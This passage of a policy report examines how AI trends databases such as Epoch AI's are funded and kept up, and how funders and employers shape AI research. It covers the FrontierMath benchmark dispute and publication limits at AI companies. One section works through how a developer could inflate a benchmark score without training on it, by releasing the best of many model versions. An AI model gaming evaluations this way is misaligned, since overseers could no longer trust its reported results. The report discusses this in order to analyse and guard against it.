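Palaeontology databases become inactive even faster. Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology’s digital databases*, surveyed 118 open databases that researchers run without a government body or state museum in charge. Nearly half became inactive within five years, which is also the usual length of a large research grant. The paper's longer-term figures are inconsistent. In the abstract, about 15% last 15 years or more, while in the main text fewer than 15% last ten years and only 5% last more than 15. Either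 set of figures is discouraging for anyone planning to run a database on successive grants.

Universities are especially likely to start databases that nobody plans to continue. Many begin as part of a master's or doctoral project, according to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, and then the student finishes or takes another job. Epoch AI's database could easily have been abandoned too, since it began as a doctoral student's side project. It is less than five years old, so it has not yet reached the age by which nearly half of the palaeontology databases had stopped.

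Dowding and colleagues found that databases lasting more than 20 years had usually relied on one or two devoted people with free or cheap hosting, joined a larger database, or let the researchers who used them add the data. The Paleobiology Database, for example, has hundreds of volunteer contributors. The Neptune database of marine microfossils relied on a single expert at a Berlin museum and had funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. When a cyberattack hit the museum, researchers lost access to the database and had to start rebuilding it from copies kept elsewhere.

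### A plant database that began charging

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a database of the genes of thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists use much as other biologists use mice. Its curators read new papers and record what each gene does, which is similar to Epoch AI's work. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) describes how TAIR survived the loss of its public funding.

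The US National Science Foundation paid for nearly all of TAIR from 1999 to 2013 through three consecutive grants. In 2009 the staff learned that the foundation would cut its support by a quarter each year until nothing was left. Plant biologists then proposed a new portal, Araport, to combine data and tools from many groups, and the foundation helped to fund it. But Araport relied on each group to find its own money and produce its own data, and it took much of its curated gene information from TAIR. The foundation was helping to pay for a new way to display the data while it phased out the grant for the TAIR staff who read the papers.

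The last four TAIR staff set up a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging for access in January 2014. In an August 2013 letter, included in Phoenix's *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions*, they told users that they had "strongly resisted the idea of subscriptions" four years earlier. They had already asked companies for voluntary sponsorship and concluded that it would always raise less than a compulsory fee and that it rewarded those who let others pay.

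Subscribers get new data a year before everyone else. Occasional users can read a few recent pages a month for free, and access is free for the poorest countries and for students on courses that use TAIR. The staff measured each institution's use of the database and charged it a roughly proportional share of the total cost, with discounts for large subscribers. A big university with few plant biologists could therefore pay less than a smaller one with many.

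TAIR was covering its costs within a year. By 2024 more than 225 academic institutions provided 61% of its subscription income, according to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*. National subscriptions provided 25% and companies 10%. TAIR still updates the database every week, according to *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026). It also paid for a new website, which took from January 2022 to May 2024 to build because parts of the old software were more than 20 years old. Our estimate for Epoch AI's database should probably include the cost of replacing software, which it currently leaves out.

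TAIR's one-year delay is similar to the arrangement suggested earlier for commercial data firms, and Epoch AI could try it too. If 225 institutions shared the $300,000 cost of the model database, each would pay about $1,300 a year, far less than Artificial Analysis has charged for a single quarter.

Limiting the newest entries to subscribers would create two difficulties for Epoch AI. Its licence lets anyone copy and redistribute its data, so one subscriber could legally share those entries with everybody else unless the institute adopted a stricter licence for them. A year's delay also matters more in AI than in plant biology. A gene's function doesn't change in that time, but journalists, students and officials without a subscription would be discussing training runs about a fifth the size of the current ones.

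A mix of funding sources might be easier to manage. VEuPathDB, a database on pathogens and the animals that carry them, combines subscriptions with competitive grants, according to a 2026 announcement from Tello-Ruiz of Phoenix Bioinformatics.

### Does the setting matter, or the money?

Universities, governments and charities all run biological databases that have lasted for decades, so a database doesn't need one particular kind of host to survive. How it is funded seems to matter more. A grant typically ends after three to five years, and the database then has to compete with new projects for money from funders who prefer novelty. However, Papers with Code closed even though it had a rich owner and no grant to renew.

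Attwood and colleagues found that the databases that survived had core support and were important to their institution's main work. At Meta, Papers with Code had core support but was not important to the company's main work. TAIR has both at Phoenix, which TAIR's staff founded to keep the database going. Epoch AI's database is also central to the institute's work, but its funding comes mainly from donors, who could stop giving. The AI Index also depends on gifts.

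Permanent funding may not be the only reason some databases last. Institutions may give it to databases that people already use, so those databases may survive partly because they were better to begin with. An endowment alone probably wouldn't keep a poor database going for 20 years, and even if it did, the database wouldn't be worth keeping.

The setting still matters indirectly, because it affects the funding and jobs available. University researchers mostly depend on grants and get little credit for maintaining datasets. A company can pay someone a permanent salary to do it, but can also move them to another project at short notice. A nonprofit can make upkeep someone's whole job and judge them on how well they do it.

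A charity called Global Change Data Lab runs Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on subjects from child mortality to energy. The charity works with researchers at the University of Oxford. The researchers get academic colleagues and the university's standing, while the charity can employ people to update charts and write software without requiring them to publish papers. This arrangement would suit AI trends research, although somebody would still have to collect the original data. Our World in Data has used Epoch AI's database for its own history of AI.

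### Whether AI agents make upkeep cheap

AI agents can already do part of each step. Epoch AI uses a language model to label the number formats that developers used in training. In a test, it mislabelled about eight of 192 models (4%). TAIR may use AI to choose which papers its curators should read first.

Suppose agents draft every entry, and a person needs 45 minutes to check a new model and 10 minutes to recheck an old one. Our earlier estimate of 2,120 hours would fall to about 560, a third of a full-time job. The annual cost would be about $80,000 plus the cost of running the agents. A professor could pay one part-time assistant to do this work.

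The person checking the entries would still be important. If an agent made mistakes in 4% of the values it entered, and each entry had ten values, about a third of the entries, or 200 out of 600 a year, would contain at least one mistake. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, but some, such as a wrong number format, would distort the compute estimates.

Agents can also make the same mistake hundreds of times. When different people misread papers in different ways, some of their errors cancel out in an average. If an agent consistently assumed the wrong format for one type of chip, its estimates for models trained on that chip would be all too high or all too low, and the error could look like a real change when developers started buying the chip. Dowding and colleagues similarly recommend keeping people involved in AI curation of fossil data, because much of what experts know about those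 data isn't written down.

Automated checks can be wrong in simpler ways. Friedrichs and Königs describe a catalogue of databases that automatically tests whether each website still works. When a database closes and its address leads to another site, the test records the database as available. Such a test would probably make the same mistake with the old Papers with Code address.

The hardest entries will also remain expensive for a while. An agent can read a paper in seconds, but some details, such as the training time of a Google model, were never published. The models that Epoch AI recently tried on its own work weren't yet good enough to replace an employee. If later models are, they could also take over much of the work of working out missing details. Running benchmarks on new models would still cost as much, because most of that money goes on computing.

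Cheap upkeep would help small university groups most, because they could maintain a list of models without paying a full salary. That would weaken one of the main reasons for preferring a nonprofit. But someone would still have to want to maintain the list after the first paper came out. Niels's version of Papers with Code currently depends on him to verify the results, just as the Neptune database depended on its curator in Berlin.

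Agents also make it easier for another group to take over a dataset when its owner loses interest, if the data are open. If Epoch AI closed tomorrow, another group could download its database and notes and continue updating them. Even with better agents, no outside group could do this for a series built on a company's private records, such as Anthropic's Economic Index. A funder who wants a dataset to outlast its owner could therefore require an open licence, regular public copies and written methods from whichever type of organisation it funds.

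### The evidence that is missing

Nobody has compared the survival of AI datasets across the five settings, and there may be too few datasets to do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% survival over five years, a researcher would need about 90 datasets from each setting, or about 450 in total. Epoch AI's large collection has 15.

Biology has enough databases to study who can keep one up to date. Imker's census covers 1,727 that appeared between 1991 and 2016, and its data are open. Somebody could add who ran each database, how it paid its staff each year, how many people used it early on and, if it stopped, why. The number of early users would help separate databases that lasted because of their funding from those that attracted funding because they were popular.

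The researcher would need a better measure of survival than a working web page. Dates of the last update are useful, but Imker could find them for only 591 databases, and a database can be updated every day and still lack most of what is new. For AI, a fairer test would be to list the important models released in one month and count how many had complete entries 60 days later. Repeating this every year would show, long before a database closed, whether it was falling behind.

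Databases that changed either their funding or their institution, but not both, would be especially informative. We can't separate the effects of funding and institution in TAIR's case, because its staff founded a new nonprofit and started charging subscribers within a few months of each other.

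## Whether funders shape the findings

Whoever pays to keep a dataset going can influence what goes into it. A funder can steer researchers by paying for some topics and not others. It can control who sees the data, or who finds out that it paid. Researchers can also change a conclusion because the funder asks them to, or because they are worried about the next grant.

Readers can see funders' influence over topics in grant records, and their control over data in contracts, if anyone publishes them. There is almost no evidence of a softened conclusion unless a draft leaks or another team repeats the work. Epoch AI is a good case for examining all three, because it publishes the size of most of its donations and one of its contracts caused a public dispute.

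### Where Epoch AI's money comes from

By November 2026, the donations with stated amounts on Epoch AI's *Funders* page came to just over $50 million:

| Donor | Total since 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
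| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |

The table leaves out gifts under $70,000, a grant from Schmidt Sciences with no stated amount, and everything clients paid. These would have to add up to about $9.75 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share of the total down to 80%.

Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's money came in the October 2026 grant, but it still provided 93% of Epoch AI's funding if that month's grants are excluded. In 2025, it gave $8.57 million of the $10.3 million Epoch AI raised, or 83%. The remaining $1.7 million would have covered about a third of that year's spending, so Epoch AI could have survived without its main donor, but as a much smaller organisation.

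Epoch AI publishes a list of its clients and the work it did for each, but doesn't say how much they paid. The list includes the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, the EU AI Office, the British government and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. It also includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, four of the developers whose models Epoch AI tracks. Arena also sells to companies it ranks, but it doesn't publish a similar list.

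Besides editorial independence, Epoch AI considers whether a client makes important decisions about AI, whether both sides will learn something, and whether the results will be public. These are preferences more than rules; for example, some work for governments stays private. Editorial independence applies to publishable results, so it doesn't help readers when a contract prevents publication.

Epoch AI also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It says these shares would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, because if AI grows quickly, the institute will need more staff and computing power, and it will have more money to pay for them. But the institute also publishes estimates of chip sales and data centre construction that could affect the same shares. It is probably too small to move the share price of a company like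 Nvidia, and the holdings are part of a diversified portfolio. Still, readers could more easily dismiss the problem if they knew how large the holdings were and whether staff could trade before a report came out.

### The donors behind the donor

*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion, most of it from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. His investment was worth billions of dollars when Anthropic went public in November 2026. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reprints part of a *New York Times* report on the investment.

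The couple moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether money from those shares will eventually reach Coefficient Giving or, through it, Epoch AI. If it reaches Epoch, Epoch's budget for measuring AI companies will depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

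Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it as Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these ties and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

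Coefficient Giving may soon receive much more money from people at AI companies. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

If these donors' money does bias Epoch AI, Epoch would probably exaggerate the pace of AI progress. An investor in Anthropic might like to read that AI is improving quickly, since that supports the share price. Evidence of rapid progress would also help Moskovitz argue, as he does, that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

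Epoch AI hasn't consistently presented AI as highly capable or close to causing major change. It reported that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of an employee, and its staff have disagreed by decades about when AI will transform society. Coefficient Giving, which funds Epoch AI, uses its figures to plan grants, so it would mislead itself by pushing for exaggerated ones. A company that pays for a benchmark to show off its next model doesn't have the same reason to want accurate results. Coefficient Giving and Epoch AI could still share blind spots, though.

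### Choosing what to measure

Funders' most obvious influence is on the choice of topics. Of Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million in funding for Epoch AI, about $3.4 million (7%) was earmarked for a public tracker of data centres, a computing budget and improvements to a mathematics benchmark. The rest was general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it sees fit.

On this evidence, Coefficient Giving doesn't closely direct the research. But earmarked money can make a big difference to a small institute. The data centre tracker received $2.74 million, about nine times our estimate of the yearly cost of maintaining the database of AI models. We don't know whether Epoch AI or its donor suggested the tracker. If Epoch AI did, the grant may have paid for work its researchers already wanted to do.

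Clients choose topics more directly. Sequoia commissioned research on how training by trial and error improves as developers spend more on it, and EPRI worked with Epoch AI on the electricity needed for AI training. Both subjects matter, and both reports could be completely accurate. But a trade union that wants to know how AI affects its members may not be able to pay for research as an investment firm or an electricity institute can. If the field relied on clients, it would mainly answer the questions of those who could pay.

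Something similar may be happening in AI research as a whole. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examines about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share funded by large technology companies rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. These papers were cited more than others and increasingly cited one another.

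The study suggests that company money affects which work gets attention, but citations don't show whether it affects what researchers conclude. Companies may also pick researchers who would have been widely cited anyway, or give them computing power that makes better experiments possible. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare researchers who got funding with similar researchers who applied for the same funding and didn't get it.

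### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical advice. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email, so that the answers wouldn't leak into the training data of AI models.

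Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. The best models at the time could solve less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper that same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't say that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

In January 2025, critics worked out that OpenAI was paying for the test and could see the problems. Some of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known either fact. They had reason to object, because keeping the problems secret was supposed to make the test fair, and OpenAI had the most to gain from a good score. Some might also have refused to help if they had known they were giving a developer a new way to measure and improve its models.

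Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* finally set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

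The contract doesn't explain all of the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, first said it had prevented the institute from disclosing who was paying. According to a later clarification, the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Staff had told some of them, but not systematically, and without naming OpenAI. Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with its contributors.

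### What OpenAI could do with the problems

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to Besiroglu. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many versions of a model on the test and releasing the one that scores highest, as developers could on Arena.

Suppose OpenAI had ten equally good versions of o3, each able to solve 25% of the problems. The early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, so each score would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points:

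√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.032

The best of ten would typically score about 1.5 standard errors too high, or 30% instead of 25%. We have no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a developer that promised not to train on a test could still gain this smaller advantage, and rival developers didn't have the same opportunity.

Epoch AI's remedy was to hold back the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems. OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions, but Epoch AI could test a model on problems whose solutions no developer had. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the other 250, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

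However, 50 problems are too few to detect a small advantage. For a model that really solves 25% of both sets, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of:

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

The two scores could easily differ by 13 points through luck alone. The held-back problems would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one that had gained five points through careful tuning.

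In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3. It scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. The difference is about four times what we would expect from chance, but it could have innocent explanations. OpenAI may have let o3 compute for longer, used a better setup or tested it on a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

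The 10% score is useful evidence about how Epoch AI treats its funders. Epoch AI published an embarrassing result about OpenAI's main product, on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for and owned. OpenAI has since worked with Epoch AI on a system for checking answers to open mathematical problems and on an audit of FrontierMath. This is only one case, and Epoch AI may have been especially careful because it was under close scrutiny after the criticism in January. Still, nobody has shown that Epoch AI changed a result to please OpenAI. The known harm came from OpenAI's control over the data and over what Epoch AI could disclose.

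### After the apology

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information proactively. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, also states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

These rules would have prevented most of the criticism. A mathematician who objected to working for OpenAI could have declined, and a journalist could have mentioned OpenAI's access when reporting the 25% score. But disclosure doesn't remove the advantage of owning a test, because a developer that discloses its funding of a benchmark and its access to most of the answers can still know more about the benchmark than its competitors do.

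Secrecy also made mistakes in the problems harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit of all 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru, so 42% had contained an error. If the benchmark had been public, anyone who solved a problem and got a different answer could have reported it, but most people who might have noticed the errors weren't allowed to see the problems.

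The errors don't seem to have helped OpenAI. When Epoch AI retested models on the corrected problems, scores rose and the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models had presumably been losing marks for correct answers. However, scores from 2025 aren't directly comparable with those from the new version, which makes it harder to follow progress over time.

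Epoch AI lists the audit as an engagement with OpenAI, so the company that owned the test was also involved in checking it. This is partly reasonable, since OpenAI has the solutions and a strong interest in getting them right. But a company that has seen its models fail on a problem should not be the one to decide whether that problem is faulty, so an auditor with no connection to either organisation would have been more convincing, particularly for deciding which 12 problems to remove.

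### Refusing the companies' money

METR has gone further than Epoch AI to avoid such problems. It accepts no money from AI companies' employees or from the companies themselves, even for evaluating their models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, employees of the leading companies can't direct other people's gifts to it either.

The rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from company staff, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it had been much stricter in practice than its written policy. It has now put a strict rule in writing, at a time when the employees have far more money to give.

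*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public. If METR received one-thousandth of that, or $112 million, it could employ its 25 technical staff for almost 19 years at Epoch AI's 2025 cost per employee.

METR could use the money. Barnes wrote that it needs people who might otherwise work at the AI companies, and that fundraising limits how many it can hire as the companies' pay rises sharply. With fewer staff, METR can run fewer evaluations and has fewer people who understand how the companies train their models. A rule that protects METR from influence could therefore make it less likely to notice when a company is wrong.

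The cost is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because METR could lose its role by accepting the money. According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that reviewers shouldn't own shares in the company. METR has also found other donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. It doesn't publish how much each gave, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on its largest donor, although they can for Epoch AI.

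The rule may also have a gap. METR accepts money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, where many people donate and the fund's staff choose the recipients. An Anthropic employee could donate to a pool without directing the money to METR, and some of it might still end up there. METR could close this gap by asking the funds not to give it money from company employees, though this would be awkward if employees became the funds' main donors.

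METR does accept free use of the companies' models, including for research unconnected to a particular evaluation. Barnes openly called this a conflicting incentive. It may influence METR more than a donation would, because METR can replace a donor but can get an unreleased Anthropic model only from Anthropic. A company that disliked a report could take longer to arrange access for the next one.

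### Paying evaluators without buying them

Some evaluators think companies should pay for evaluations, as they pay for financial audits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, charges market rates. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payments that depend on the outcome, and staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on that company's evaluation. Charging for evaluations lets Apollo grow with demand instead of waiting for donors, but a company that dislikes its findings can hire another evaluator next time.

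Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In a pool, every developer could pay a fixed fee, and a separate body could choose who evaluates whom. An evaluator could then criticise Anthropic without losing Anthropic's money, because Anthropic would have no say in its next assignment. The separate body would itself need protection from the companies, which would probably want seats on its board.

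Rules about money also don't cover other ways to reward an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators, AI companies and their shared donors are so closely connected that a charity standing between them doesn't make the evaluators independent. It asks how we would feel about a similar arrangement for the oil or tobacco industry.

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) reports that one person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. The answer on the evaluators' standard checklist was still "No", because the question covers only whether staff currently work for the company. METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. The scientific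 journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Friendships between researchers and company staff are even harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks financial auditing standards would require METR to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic. Such a rule might be right for a formal audit with legal consequences, but in measuring trends it could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, and companies might find their replacements easier to mislead.

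I think Epoch AI's approach is reasonable for most of its work and METR's is better for judging whether a particular company is safe. An error in a database of 3,700 models affects each developer only slightly, and others can check the sources. A report on one company can affect its share price and how regulators treat it, and much of the evidence is private. FrontierMath is more like METR's work than like the database, which is why OpenAI's ownership of it was such a problem.

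### The evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have much better evidence on whether sponsors affect findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that each compared drug and medical device studies with and without company sponsorship.

Sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than unsponsored ones and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would have favourable results and 67 would have favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often.

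The sponsored studies didn't look worse on most of the usual quality measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. So a careful reader could check the methods and still miss the bias. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcomes most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. It may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs it already expects to work, in which case some of the difference wouldn't be bias.

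AI developers can similarly choose which benchmarks to report, how long a model may compute and which rival to compare it with. The medical findings are therefore a good reason to be careful with a developer's tests of its own models and with benchmarks it commissions. They are much less relevant to Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI, because a foundation funding a broad database isn't selling one of the products in it. A closer medical comparison would be a charity that pays for a national register of cancer patients, but the Cochrane review didn't cover such cases.

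### How to find out

Repeating the Cochrane comparison for AI trends research would take many studies. Suppose half of the independent studies favour a developer and sponsorship raises that share by 27%, to about 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 210 sponsored studies and 210 independent ones. Epoch AI completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to supply enough sponsored studies, and many of its projects don't favour or disfavour anyone.

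Estimates of training compute offer a quicker test, because companies sometimes disclose the true figure later. Researchers could check whether Epoch AI had overestimated its clients' training compute more than that of other developers, using old versions of its database to find what it had estimated before each disclosure. If its errors are as large as its "confident" grade implies, about 43 disclosures from each group would be enough to detect a 1.5-fold difference. However, the largest developers now disclose very little, so most of the cases would come from smaller companies and earlier years.

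That test wouldn't reveal work that a client had prevented Epoch AI from publishing. To account for such work, the institute could keep a public register of commissions and add each project when it signs the contract. Each entry would name the client, the question, the owner of the data and anyone who can delay publication. When governments need secrecy, the institute could leave out the client and the question but still count the project. After a few years, readers could see how many projects each type of client had commissioned and how many had led to a public report.

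A funder could also test directly whether funding affects conclusions by giving several teams the same data and the same question, such as how fast the cost of running AI models is falling. The funder would randomly assign some teams to work under contract to a developer and others on a grant from a foundation. The teams' answers would differ whoever paid them, just as the MIT and Epoch AI estimates of falling prices differ. But if the developer's teams consistently found faster progress than the foundation's, the data couldn't be the reason. With ten teams on each side at $50,000 a team, the experiment would cost $1 million, less than a twentieth of Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI.

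## Whether inside access is worth limits on publishing

A funder can influence a study through a contract, but an employer can stop its staff from publishing a study at all. A researcher who joins an AI company accepts that risk in exchange for access to data. At OpenAI, the data include records of what people ask ChatGPT and what the company's agents do. Outside the company, the researcher could publish freely but would have to estimate much of this information or do without it.

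Whether inside access is worth limits on publishing depends on the research question. An economist who wants to know how people in different jobs use ChatGPT can survey them or read what OpenAI publishes, but only OpenAI has the full record of their conversations. By contrast, anyone can look up benchmark scores for released models, so a researcher who only wants to compare those scores would gain little from inside access.

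### How companies review their researchers' papers

AI companies publish little about how they review research, so most of what outsiders know comes from current and former staff. Brundage, for example, said he left OpenAI partly because of its publishing limits.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had become much more reluctant to publish. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes new rules, including a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine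 the lab releasing the original Transformer paper today.

A company that has paid for a discovery has an ordinary commercial reason not to give it to OpenAI straight away. But researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Holding back a comparison that makes Google look bad doesn't protect any invention. DeepMind maintains that the changes help researchers by giving them clarity early on, according to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

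Six months is a long delay in this field. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it more than doubles in that time (√5 ≈ 2.2).

Refusing publication does more damage than delaying it, because refusals can bias the published record even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten studies, five of them favourable to its products. The company's reviewers approve all five and two of the others. Readers then see seven studies, 71% of them favourable, although the true share is 50%. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many studies the reviewers had rejected.

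### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. In December, *WIRED* reported that he had been frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

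Much of this story depends on anonymous sources. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) refers to four sources and internal documents. Anonymous sources described the farewell message and said that at least one other team member had left. They also made the most serious claim, that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on job losses and other economic harms.

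OpenAI's side is better documented. *WIRED* saw an internal message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was the leading company putting AI into the world. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, publicly denied that OpenAI suppressed research. He said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

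Kwon may have meant that researchers should suggest remedies when they report a problem. Or he may have meant that OpenAI should wait to report a problem until it has a remedy, which would delay the findings governments most need to see early. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle this, because a larger team can still publish selectively.

The team's place in the company gave outsiders another reason for doubt. It had been part of Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI disbanded when he left, according to Fortune (2024). Under the new arrangement, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes as an expert in damage control. Researchers who answer to the executive in charge of public affairs may drop an awkward topic without being told to.

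OpenAI has published unwelcome findings since then, including its agents' high failure rates. But those reports were about AI's effect on OpenAI's own research, so they don't show how the company would handle evidence that ChatGPT was putting people out of work. OpenAI also supports outside economists through its Economic Research Exchange. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains how its economic research team chooses topics, starting from the team's strong belief that AI is "transformational", which an economist elsewhere might treat as an open question.

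Cunningham now works at METR, whose *Tom Cunningham* page lists his subjects as time horizons, benchmarks and models of how AI could speed up its own development. In July 2026, METR posted his survey of ways to compare AI agents and, with Parker Whitfill, a discussion of the economics of AI that improves itself. At OpenAI, he co-authored a study of how people use ChatGPT. He has more freedom to publish at METR, but he couldn't repeat that study there without OpenAI's help, because the conversations belong to OpenAI.

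### The subjects companies write about least

One economist's departure isn't enough to show whether companies generally avoid awkward subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

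They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas of risk. For comparison, the last column below gives our rough estimate of how many papers the companies would have published on each subject if it had made up the same share of their output as it did of the universities'.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
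| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

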